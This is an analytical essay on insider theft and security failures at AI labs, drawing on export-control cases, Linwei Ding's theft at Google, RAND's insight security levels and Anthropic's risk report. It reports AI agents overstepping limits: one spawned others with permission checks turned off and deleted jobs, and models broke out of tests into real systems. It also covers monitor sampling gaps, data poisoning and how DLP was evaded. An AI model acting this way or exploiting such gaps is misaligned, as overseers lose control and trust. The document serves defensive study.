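Making rules easy to follow helps only with people who intend to follow them. Most of the export cases came from carelessness, but the few in which people knew the rule matter more to an AI lab. Someone trying to take something will look for a route that nobody is watching, and may not need to take a file.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

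J. Reece Roth, a physicist at the University of Tennessee, was developing for the Air Force a way to steer drones with plasma (electrically charged gas). He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to the project's technical data. In 2006 the university's export control officer warned him that the work was subject to export controls, but he still took some of the data on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011, ruling that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was illegal, but not that he knew the data was on the US Munitions List.

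Roth apparently just wanted capable students on his project. Export law makes it a crime to knowingly break the rule, whether or not the person is helping a foreign government. A lab is more likely to employ someone like Roth than a spy. He had already heard the warning, so more training wouldn't have stopped him. As at Microwave Engineering, the person who knew the rule needed the power to enforce it.

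RTX's employees took work laptops holding missile data into countries where the ITAR forbade it, including Iran, Lebanon and Russia. They seem to have been careless rather than malicious, but a border officer can copy a laptop's files whatever the traveller's intentions. Google automatically limits the network access of employees who travel to China, Iran or North Korea, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of one of its engineers. Those limits don't protect files already on the laptop, so it is safer to lend the traveller an empty one.

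### Nineteen months at Google

The engineer was Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train its AI models. He was authorised to read confidential documents about the data centres. On 21 May 2022 he uploaded 129 files to his personal Google account, according to The Wire China, and he kept uploading until May 2023.

Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes this as a way of evading Google's data loss prevention system, which monitors files leaving the company. Presumably, the new PDFs lacked the names or labels that would have marked the originals as sensitive.

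By the time of the trial, prosecutors counted more than 14,000 pages, 2,425 of which contained alleged trade secrets. Ding took know-how for building the machines that train models, but not the models themselves. The alleged secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a card for fast communication between them.

While he was copying, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. He spent five months in China from October 2022, helped the start-up look for investors, and then founded his own company. He did not tell Google about either company.

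Google first noticed Ding's activity in December 2023, when he uploaded another 66 files. Some contained information about employees, so the security team suspected that he was changing jobs and might recruit colleagues. An investigator called him by video on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said he wasn't leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

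Three weeks later, Google received a tip that Ding had pitched his company to investors on stage in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 587 days after the first one. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was abroad.

Google had a record of Ding's uploads but didn't look at it, whereas FLIR had no adequate record of what its employees opened. The investigator relied on Ding's word on 8 December, when a search of his upload history would probably have found the other files. When a lab finds one suspicious upload, it should check the person's earlier ones before asking for an explanation.

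In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that Google didn't protect the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. More than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). His lawyer said of the labels, "No one seemed to know what the system was." The indictment, by contrast, describes the secrets as accessible only to employees whose work involved them.

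The law requires a company to take reasonable measures to keep a trade secret, and the jury evidently thought Google had done so. This is a low standard, and a lab's firewall may meet it in court yet still be too weak to prevent a theft.

In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He let the theft convictions stand, although the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI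 trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

It is worrying that a thief as clumsy as Ding lasted 19 months at a company with Google's resources, and that he was caught because he advertised himself. Someone who took the same files and kept quiet might still work there. But Google may not have lost much. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone, although he downloaded them to his own computer shortly before he resigned.

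Prison sentences for this kind of crime probably won't deter many people. Roth got four years for sharing research with his students. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company developing missile-detection technology, got 46 months after pleading guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Gong was a US citizen, so restricting access by nationality would not have excluded him.

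### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in a conference room that executives used. According to the allegations in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting, the engineer, a Saudi national, was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. He also allegedly used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and work out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot.

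If the charge is true, the weights were probably irrelevant. People speak about 150 words a minute, so an hour-long meeting contains about 9,000 words, or 18 pages. Executives might discuss which research had failed, what the next model would do and when the company planned to release it. File controls would not detect the loss of this information, because no file would have moved.

The engineer's alleged use of the AI tool would have been possible even if the tool searched only files he was allowed to open, provided those files included the travel documents. Without the tool, he would have had to find them by hand, and he might have given up or left a conspicuous trail of searches. This is another reason to log what people ask an AI assistant.

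Some former employees weren't surprised by the arrest. Five people told Reuters that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Most of the company's code was in a single library, and anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The library's size and complexity may once have put thieves off, but an AI agent can now search all of it. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting site GitHub and the chat service Slack.

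OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate libraries with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. These accounts are consistent if OpenAI began with everything open and has been restricting parts of it since. In August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reportedly moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure. Such a large commitment suggests that the company thought a lot of work remained.

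Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", describing their priorities in a close race. OpenAI disputes that it neglected the problem, and five unnamed people can't establish what thousands of employees experienced. But the five described the code library specifically, and OpenAI disputes only part of their description.

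### Hiring people who know how spies work

AI labs now hire from US intelligence agencies and the FBI to guard against espionage, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The company has also installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and its national security advisers include a former deputy director of the CIA. At Meta, the team building the most advanced models has a building that is closed to other employees, and even a senior vice-president needs approval to visit.

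In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they joined. Hiring checks can do little about that, so an organization has to keep paying attention to people who were trustworthy when it hired them.

A former intelligence officer should be better than an engineer at noticing when an employee is being recruited. She knows that a recruiter may begin with a flattering invitation to speak at a conference, and may not ask for anything secret for a year. But the CIA had plenty of such officers and still took nine years to catch Aldrich Ames. A team that watches employees also keeps records of their travel, messages and money problems in one place, which would be useful to a foreign agency looking for recruits. The team's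 own members therefore need watching too, preferably by someone who doesn't report to them.

### A method that fits on a page

The central formula of the *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, is one line long:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers the network computes from the text, with one row per token. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K compares every token with every other. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a row in Q or K, stops the results from growing too large, and softmax turns them into proportions that add to 1. The network uses these proportions to mix the rows of V, so the most relevant tokens contribute most to each token's result.

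Google's researchers published this in 2017. If they had kept it secret, someone could have leaked it on a sheet of paper. A page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a 2-terabyte weights file is roughly 670 million times bigger. If a limit on outgoing data slowed the transfer of that file to three weeks, the page would still get out in about three thousandths of a second. The limit also wouldn't prevent someone from explaining the idea in conversation.

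The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's earlier work on weights to this kind of knowledge. Its definition of algorithmic insights includes network designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more cheaply, but excludes weights and raw data.

How hard an insight is to protect depends on how easy it is to remember, how many people need it, what forms it exists in and whether outsiders can infer it. A short idea is easier to remember than 50,000 lines of code. If 400 engineers need an idea for their work, any of them could reveal it. The same training recipe may exist as code, on a slide and in its inventor's head, and each copy needs a different defence. Competitors can also guess part of a design from a model's speed or its answers.

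Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, and some of the most important insights are very short. A company therefore may not be able to give its most valuable insights the strongest protection, the way it usually can with other possessions.

Model weights are worth more to most thieves than a training method, because a thief can use a stolen model that day but would still need chips, data and engineers to use the method. For a thief who has those, the method may be worth more, since it will improve every model they train afterwards.

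Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language performance about every eight months, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. If a rival whose methods were 16 months behind learned everything the leading lab knows, it would gain two halvings, and its existing computers could do the work of four times as many. That advantage would shrink over time, because the rival's own researchers would gradually have made the same discoveries anyway.

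In practice, much know-how is lost when people take it elsewhere. When Ding was applying for jobs in China, a recruiter passed on a company's worry that Google's systems were so specific to Google that its employees might not adapt well elsewhere. An investor later turned down his start-up because the technical details weren't explained in enough depth to judge. Even with fourteen thousand pages, Ding didn't have a convincing account of how to build the system. A compact idea like the transformer would be much easier to transfer than the design of a whole data centre.

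### RAND's five levels for know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a lab's insights, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Six are new, and most of these involve watching or talking to people. The six are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of employees in conversation, learning from former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away.

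Twenty experts helped judge which attackers could carry out which attacks. They thought that even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could carry out some of them, including those that use former employees or stolen passwords. They worried most about spying through people, which includes getting an employee to unknowingly reveal too much at a party.

The report sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. They correspond to the same five groups of attackers as RAND's levels for weights, and each level adds to the one below.

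| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds | What a researcher would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection and private AI systems for internal tests | Almost nothing |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it, and the lab has set procedures for people who leave | She can't read every project |
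| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with lists of members, and controls on copying text and capturing screens | She needs permission to discuss her work with a friend on another team |
| ISL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Encryption between compartments, two people present for the most sensitive work, and soundproof rooms | She has to report relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel |
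| ISL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Isolated buildings, and nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments | She can't work from home, and may have to live on site |

ISL3 would have made Ding's theft harder. Controls on copying text would have interfered with his first step, and software that looks for unusual behaviour might have detected him turning 129 notes into PDFs in a day. He could still have photographed his screen with a phone, but he would have had to take 14,000 photographs out of his colleagues' sight.

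These levels, like those for weights, are based on untested expert judgement, and the experts again disagreed mostly about the higher ones. Some people from ordinary computer security doubted that shielding and soundproofing were worth the money, while most from intelligence work thought them essential against states. The OpenAI charge partly supports the second group because it concerns a device in a room. But soundproof walls wouldn't have stopped a recorder inside the room, and searching the room regularly is much cheaper.

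A lab can protect different things at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, because it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. That seems a sensible place to start, but level 2 isn't designed to stop insiders from taking the insights.

### What compartments prevent and what they cost

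RAND's main recommendation for protecting insights is *compartmentalization*, which means dividing sensitive work so that each person knows only the parts she needs. If 500 researchers all know the ten secret methods in a lab's training recipe, one disloyal researcher can give away the whole recipe. If the lab instead divides the researchers into five groups of 100 and gives each group a different two methods, she can give away only two.

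This protects well against a foreign agency with one agent inside, but much less well against a competitor that hires openly. If a tenth of the researchers leave every year, each group will lose ten people. A rival needs to hire only one from each group to collect all ten methods, and the new hires could share what they know openly at work.

Ten methods make 45 possible pairs. If every researcher knows all ten, any of them might notice that two methods interfere with each other or work unusually well together. After the division, each group knows only one pair, so nobody below the leadership can compare the methods in the other 40. The lab can let a few leaders see everything, but this makes them the most valuable targets for recruitment, so ISL5 forbids it for the most sensitive compartments.

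The Manhattan Project offers evidence both for and against internal firewalls. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted strict compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer let scientists at Los Alamos talk fairly freely across groups. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Stricter compartments would have limited what he learned about other people's work, but he would still have known a great deal because he was working on the central problem of that design himself.

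In a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy had created a danger at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee. Workers there were purifying uranium without knowing what it was for. They stored it in ways that could have started a nuclear chain reaction, because nobody had told them that a much smaller amount is dangerous when dissolved in water. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the problem. Feynman had to insist that the army let him explain the physics, and the plant then changed its procedures.

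Feynman also supervised a group of young soldiers who did calculations on punch-card machines without knowing why. They had solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them what the work was for, they solved nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Some of the speedup came from a better way of organizing the cards, and Feynman may have embellished the story, which he told 30 years later. Even if secrecy accounted for only a small part of the difference, that delay would matter to a lab in a close race.

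Oak Ridge is the more troubling example, because the people who made the mistake couldn't have found it by being more careful. An AI lab could have the same problem. One team might know that a new training method rewards a model for pleasing its grader, and another might know that the grader ignores certain kinds of deception. Either fact alone could look like a minor flaw, and if the two teams can't talk, nobody will connect the two facts until the model is in use.

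Compartments may also weaken internal criticism of the lab. An employee can't object to a project she doesn't know exists, and she will find it hard to argue with a colleague who says the reassuring evidence is in a file she can't open. OpenAI's staff could complain about the shared code library because they could see how much of it was open to them. At ISL4, the lab would also review what employees publish and restrict what they post on social media. An honest manager would use those rules to protect a training method, but a less honest one could also use them to hide an embarrassing test result.

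There is little direct evidence that secrecy has silenced safety concerns in this way at AI labs, but successful silencing would be hard to detect. RAND includes whistleblower protection at ISL2, which should help people who already know something. Because others may not know enough to raise a concern, a lab could also let a few safety reviewers look into every compartment and discuss what they find with each other. They should report to someone outside research. Their broad knowledge would make them a security risk, so the lab would have to vet and watch them as closely as it does those who can copy the weights. The risk seems worth taking, at least below ISL5, because an undetected flaw in a powerful model could do more harm than a stolen method.

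RAND's experts generally agreed that stopping strong attackers would require strong security and that this would be expensive, but they disagreed over whether the secrets were worth it. That depends on the method, so a lab shouldn't put everything in compartments. It could pick the five or ten ideas that would help a rival most and take the rival longest to discover, restrict access to those, and open each one to the rest of the lab once competitors have caught up.

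### When people change jobs

In August 2022 the chairman of the Chinese start-up asked Ding to tell its engineers about a Google document library, and asked whether there were any confidentiality requirements. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that "knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". He was partly right, because an engineer may take her general skill and experience to a new employer. But a trade secret is still a trade secret if she has memorized it, and there is no simple legal test for distinguishing it from her general skill and experience.

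In California, where most of the leading labs are, a lab generally can't stop a departing employee from joining a competitor. State law voids contracts that forbid someone to work for a rival, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. In some other states, courts can block a new job if the employee would inevitably use her old employer's secrets in it, but a California appeals court rejected that approach in 2002.

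The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets a similar limit. A court can order someone not to use or reveal a secret, but it can't forbid her to take a job. It can put conditions on the job only with evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret, and what she knows isn't enough. So a lab has a strong case against an employee who copies 500 files on her way out, but almost none if she only remembers the five best ideas in them.

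These rules make security harder but have helped AI research, since people have carried ideas between companies throughout the field's growth. They also let a researcher who thinks her lab is reckless leave without giving up her career. Britain allows reasonable restrictions, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some staff from joining rivals for up to a year. At the historical pace, the field's methods would become nearly three times as efficient in that time. Much of what those people remembered would then be out of date, though a method nobody else had discovered would be just as valuable.

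A California lab can still remind people who leave exactly which methods are secret, which is fairer than a contract that covers everything they heard at work. It can also pay well enough that fewer of them go. On the day someone resigns, it should check their recent downloads and close any access they don't need to finish their work. Ding gave notice on 26 December 2023, with 5 January as his last day, but Google didn't lock his laptop until the tip arrived on 29 December.

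## Finding failures, reporting them and testing the barrier

Google took 587 days to find Linwei Ding's first uploads, which is quick compared with the export cases. Boeing's foreign staff began downloading military files from the company library in 2013. Boeing reported its violations in 24 disclosures between December 2017 and September 2022, according to *Sky-High Penalty* (2024), a note on the case by the law firm Clifford Chance. The government therefore heard about a download from 2013 roughly four years later at the earliest, and perhaps more than eight years later.

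### How long failures lasted

| Case | First release | When the company knew or told the regulator | Settlement | First release to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's library | 2013 | Disclosures from December 2017 to September 2022 | February 2024 | 10 to 11 years |
| RTX's subsidiary Collins Aerospace | 2014 | Before August 2024 | August 2024 | About 10 years |
| Intevac | Early 2007 | By 5 June 2007 | 2014 | About 7 years |
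| Microwave Engineering | December 2009 | The compliance officer knew by May 2010 | 2016 | More than 6 years |

The companies knew about the problems for part of this time. Intevac discovered its engineer's access within about six months, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not settle the case until 2014. Microwave Engineering's compliance officer noticed the problem while it was still happening, and in a headline, Export Law Blog attributed the $100,000 fine to the company's delay in disclosing the problem.

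RTX reported at least one recent release fairly quickly. Data on the F-22 display reached Shanghai in January 2023, and RTX had disclosed it by the time of the settlement 19 months later. But someone had misclassified the part in 2018, and the mistake went unnoticed for more than four years before it led to the release.

For an AI lab, how long a theft goes unnoticed matters most. Suppose a thief needs 23 days to get a model past the lab's limit on outgoing data. If the lab takes four years to notice, as Boeing may have done, the thief could repeat the theft about 60 times.

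### What disclosure earns

The State Department treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty, and BIS's guidelines roughly halve the starting penalty. That discount alone gives a company little reason to report a violation. Suppose the fine is *F* if the regulator finds the violation and *F*/2 if the company reports it. If the regulator would find an unreported violation with probability *p*, staying silent costs *pF* on average, so reporting is cheaper only if *p* is above one half. Federal auditors found that the government rarely checked, which suggests that *p* is usually much lower.

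Defence companies have stronger reasons to disclose. The ITAR require anyone who knows of a transfer to China, or to another country under the policy of denial, to tell the State Department immediately, so Boeing had little choice but to report the downloads in China once it knew of them. The department can also bar a company from exporting military items, which Clifford Chance says would have made it nearly impossible for Boeing to operate. A company that needs the department's approval for future contracts has good reason not to hide a violation from it.

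The government normally has five years to bring civil charges of this kind, which gives companies a reason not to look for violations. Boeing signed several agreements that suspended this time limit, and the department counted them in Boeing's favour. Without them, it might have been too late to bring charges over some of the oldest downloads.

AI labs have less to lose by staying silent, because they don't depend on export approvals as a missile maker does. Unpublished weights probably need no licence for most destinations. The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could cut off access to Anthropic's models, which gives labs some reason to stay on good terms with the government. But a lab might also fear that reporting a leak would lead to a similar order.

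### What a settlement makes a company do

The State Department suspended $100 million of RTX's $200 million penalty and $24 million of Boeing's $51 million penalty so that the companies could spend the money on compliance improvements the department approves. A company would have to spend some of this money on compliance anyway, so the suspended part is a mild punishment. But the arrangement lets the government check the spending, and RTX's chief financial officer must certify the accounts.

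The agreement with RTX runs for three years and requires an outside *special compliance officer*. RTX had to propose at least three candidates, and the department had to approve the choice. Unless the department grants a waiver, the officer can't have worked for RTX or represented it in the previous five years. The officer also can't do either for five years after the agreement ends, which makes it harder for RTX to reward a lenient officer with a job.

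The officer reports to RTX's chief executive, has access to staff, records and buildings, and sends the company and the department a report every six months. The officer may also report any compliance problem directly to the department without asking anyone at RTX. That power would have helped Microwave Engineering's compliance officer when the company's president was breaking the rule.

After two years, RTX may ask to replace the outsider with one of its own employees. An employee would know the company better but would also have a career there to protect. The agreement still applies if the business is merged or sold. RTX also has six months to apply the measures to any company it acquires. That requirement addresses a problem that had occurred at both RTX and Precision Castparts.

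Boeing also had to appoint an outside officer. Clifford Chance lists other requirements, including two audits by separate auditors, an automated export compliance system and training for all employees on sending controlled data electronically. Boeing already had hundreds of full-time trade compliance staff, so it probably had enough people who knew the rules.

A lab could adopt the outside officer without waiting for a scandal. The officer would need to see the lab's most sensitive systems to judge them, which would give spies another person to recruit. It would be safer to let the officer inspect permissions and logs but not open the weights.

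### Whether the repairs worked

Boeing's second leak of Air Force One documents to India is poor evidence of whether the training it promised after the first leak would have worked. According to Clifford Chance, the government charged Boeing with failing to provide that training. FLIR had likewise reported corrective measures that it hadn't carried out.

Other companies had new violations years after their first case. United Technologies received a charging letter in 2012, and RTX, which it later became part of, settled in 2024. BAE Systems settled in 2011, and its US subsidiary settled in 2026. These companies are enormous and have thousands of controlled products, so a second case doesn't prove that the repairs made after the first one failed. The repairs may also have made the companies better at finding violations.

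Suppose a company has 100 improper releases a year, and finds and reports 10 of them. After it improves its barrier and its auditing, it has only 40 a year but finds and reports 20. Reported releases have doubled, while actual releases have fallen by 60%. An outsider who sees only the reports would think the barrier had got worse.

A company can avoid this problem by planting harmless failures and counting how many its staff detect. Because it knows how many it planted, it can calculate the share they missed. The export settlements contain no such measurement. RTX's agreement runs until August 2027, so it is too early to judge whether it has worked.

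### How AI labs have found their failures

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes several failures. The longest lasted 11 months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the 186-page document by the security blog ai.rud.is. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 contractors, vetted only by the firms that supplied them, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models.

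The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later scanned the transcripts it had kept and, excluding deliberate safety tests, flagged 62. It found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. This is reassuring, but the scan couldn't cover transcripts that no longer existed.

In April 2026, an outside tip revealed that contractors were using Anthropic's models beyond their assigned work. They had exploited a flaw in a data-collection system to get an access key. This route had been open for several weeks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For about two weeks, the contractors could reach Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day. It reported that nobody had reached the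 weights or customer data.

Another incident was noticed because it caused damage. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent a task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If the agent had copied files instead, the incident might have gone unnoticed.

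Anthropic found another set of failures only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched its own old test transcripts and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organization's systems. It reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, so the search took nine days at most. As with Ding's uploads, the records already existed, but nobody had examined them.

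Anthropic monitors much of its internal use, but unevenly. According to ai.rud.is, it checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in this less-monitored traffic.

If the monitor picks each request independently at a rate of 0.2 percent, the chance that it misses all of *n* improper requests is 0.998ⁿ. Someone could make 100 improper requests with an 82 percent chance that the monitor saw none of them, and would need to make about 350 before it was more likely than not to see one. At a rate of 25 percent, the monitor would see at least one of ten improper requests 94 percent of the time, but it would still have to recognize the request as improper.

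A researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking this monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to be using AI to search central records of its critical work for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. That would help with the problem of unread records, provided the system also covers the employees and clusters the current one misses.

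These disclosures also make Anthropic look worse than a lab that publishes nothing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, thezvi called some of the revelations alarming but would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and was surprised that the company chose to admit them all. Comparing labs by their published failures can mislead in the same way as comparing Boeing with a company that never searched.

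### What labs must report, and to whom

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with the security of powerful models. They differ most over whether a lab has to report stolen weights before anyone gets hurt.

| Rule | Which loss of weights counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | Unauthorized access, tampering or theft that results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency in an emergency |
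| RAISE Act | The version that legislators passed covered theft or unauthorized access that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later changes brought the law closer to California's | 72 hours after the lab determines that an incident happened | New York state, with a new oversight office in its financial regulator |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Five days after the lab becomes aware, for the first report | The EU's AI Office |

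New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, and labs that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

Suppose an engineer sells the weights of an unreleased model and the buyer hasn't used them yet. A lab that had signed the EU code would have five days to report the theft. Under SB 53's definition, the theft alone wouldn't be a reportable incident, because nobody has died or been injured. That is a strange threshold, since a warning is most useful before the buyer does anything.

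SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties", and to follow what they publish. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers the protection of weights. But each lab decides how much to promise, as a defence company does in a technology control plan, so a lab can fully comply with a weak standard and still have its weights leak.

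The EU code asks each lab to name the attackers its security should stop. These have to include insiders, but the lab has some freedom to choose which ones. A lab might plan for a curious salesperson and exclude the engineers who can reach the weights, and it isn't obvious that this would break the code.

None of these rules clearly covers an ordinary failure of an internal firewall. If wrongly set permissions let a product engineer open a restricted weights store, and she copies nothing, the lab may not have to report it. Export law, by contrast, treats releasing a controlled drawing to the wrong colleague as a violation, even if the colleague does no harm. The AI rules also focus on models and their weights, so a researcher could take a lab's five best training methods to a competitor without triggering any of the three.

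All three deadlines start when the lab learns of an incident or decides that one happened. If a lab took four years to notice a theft, as Boeing may have done with its downloads, a 15-day deadline would add only about 1 percent to the delay, so a duty to search for incidents would matter more than a shorter deadline. The rules could require labs to test their barriers regularly and report the results, including how many planted failures their staff missed.

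Tips helped expose both Ding and Anthropic's contractors, so it also matters who feels safe giving them. SB 53 protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but most of its protections cover only staff whose job is to manage those risks. An engineer who notices an open folder may not qualify, and a contractor is even less likely to.

The federal government has relied more on individual arrangements. In June, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks in return for the end of the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The agreement didn't cover its competitors. The same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed that all leading developers should have to test their models, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them. In November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that lab security should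 be a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

Officials have struggled to find out even who was told about known incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't fully explained which of its security events it had disclosed to any government body, or whether the three break-ins by its models were the only ones. Anthropic had found those three by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The EU was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents, according to RBC's *Bloomberg узнал о подготовке расследований ЕС против OpenAI и Anthropic*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Those cases concern models that got out of tests, so they may do little to clarify what a lab must report about its own staff.

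### How well labs protect their weights now

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, which is roughly enough security to stop criminals but not a capable government. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters couldn't independently verify the report.

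Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the paper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider may miss defences that a lab keeps secret and may also credit it with published ones that don't work. Anthropic's 11-month filter failure, for example, would have been hard to see from outside.

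Anthropic's own documents support the rating on an important point. According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic's security standard still did not cover "sophisticated insiders" or state programs that specifically target the company. In its August report, Anthropic kept both out of scope and said that no leading AI developer, itself included, was good enough to stop them.

SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees, so a lab that leaves the employees closest to the weights out of scope can hardly claim to have fully reached it, regardless of what RAND could see from outside. OpenAI's position is harder to judge without a similar public statement.

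The February report lists ten notable controls on weights. They include two-person approval, limits on outgoing data, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that only approved company devices can connect to systems holding weights. The system also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so a thief can't use a stolen login for them on their own computer. These controls are good defences against outsiders but do less against an engineer using her work laptop at her desk. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls in the August version without identifying the six, so readers can't tell which controls have limits.

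There has been little independent checking. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers only that section of the August report and relies on the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee it, can request an outside review of the whole report but hadn't done so, according to thezvi. Anthropic has since promised to give embedded evaluators deeper access.

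Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. Each new data centre gives attackers another target, and the hosting companies aren't all equally secure. Better safeguards can also make theft more attractive. If a lab checks its customers carefully and makes its models hard to distil, someone who wants the dangerous capabilities has more reason to steal the weights.

Rosen said the labs would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

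Anthropic has made some progress on isolation. In October, it reported that it had built prototype environments to find out how much extreme security would slow its work. It had put off equally strict physical protections, but planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also wrote that it couldn't promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Outsiders therefore have to judge the barrier by testing it.

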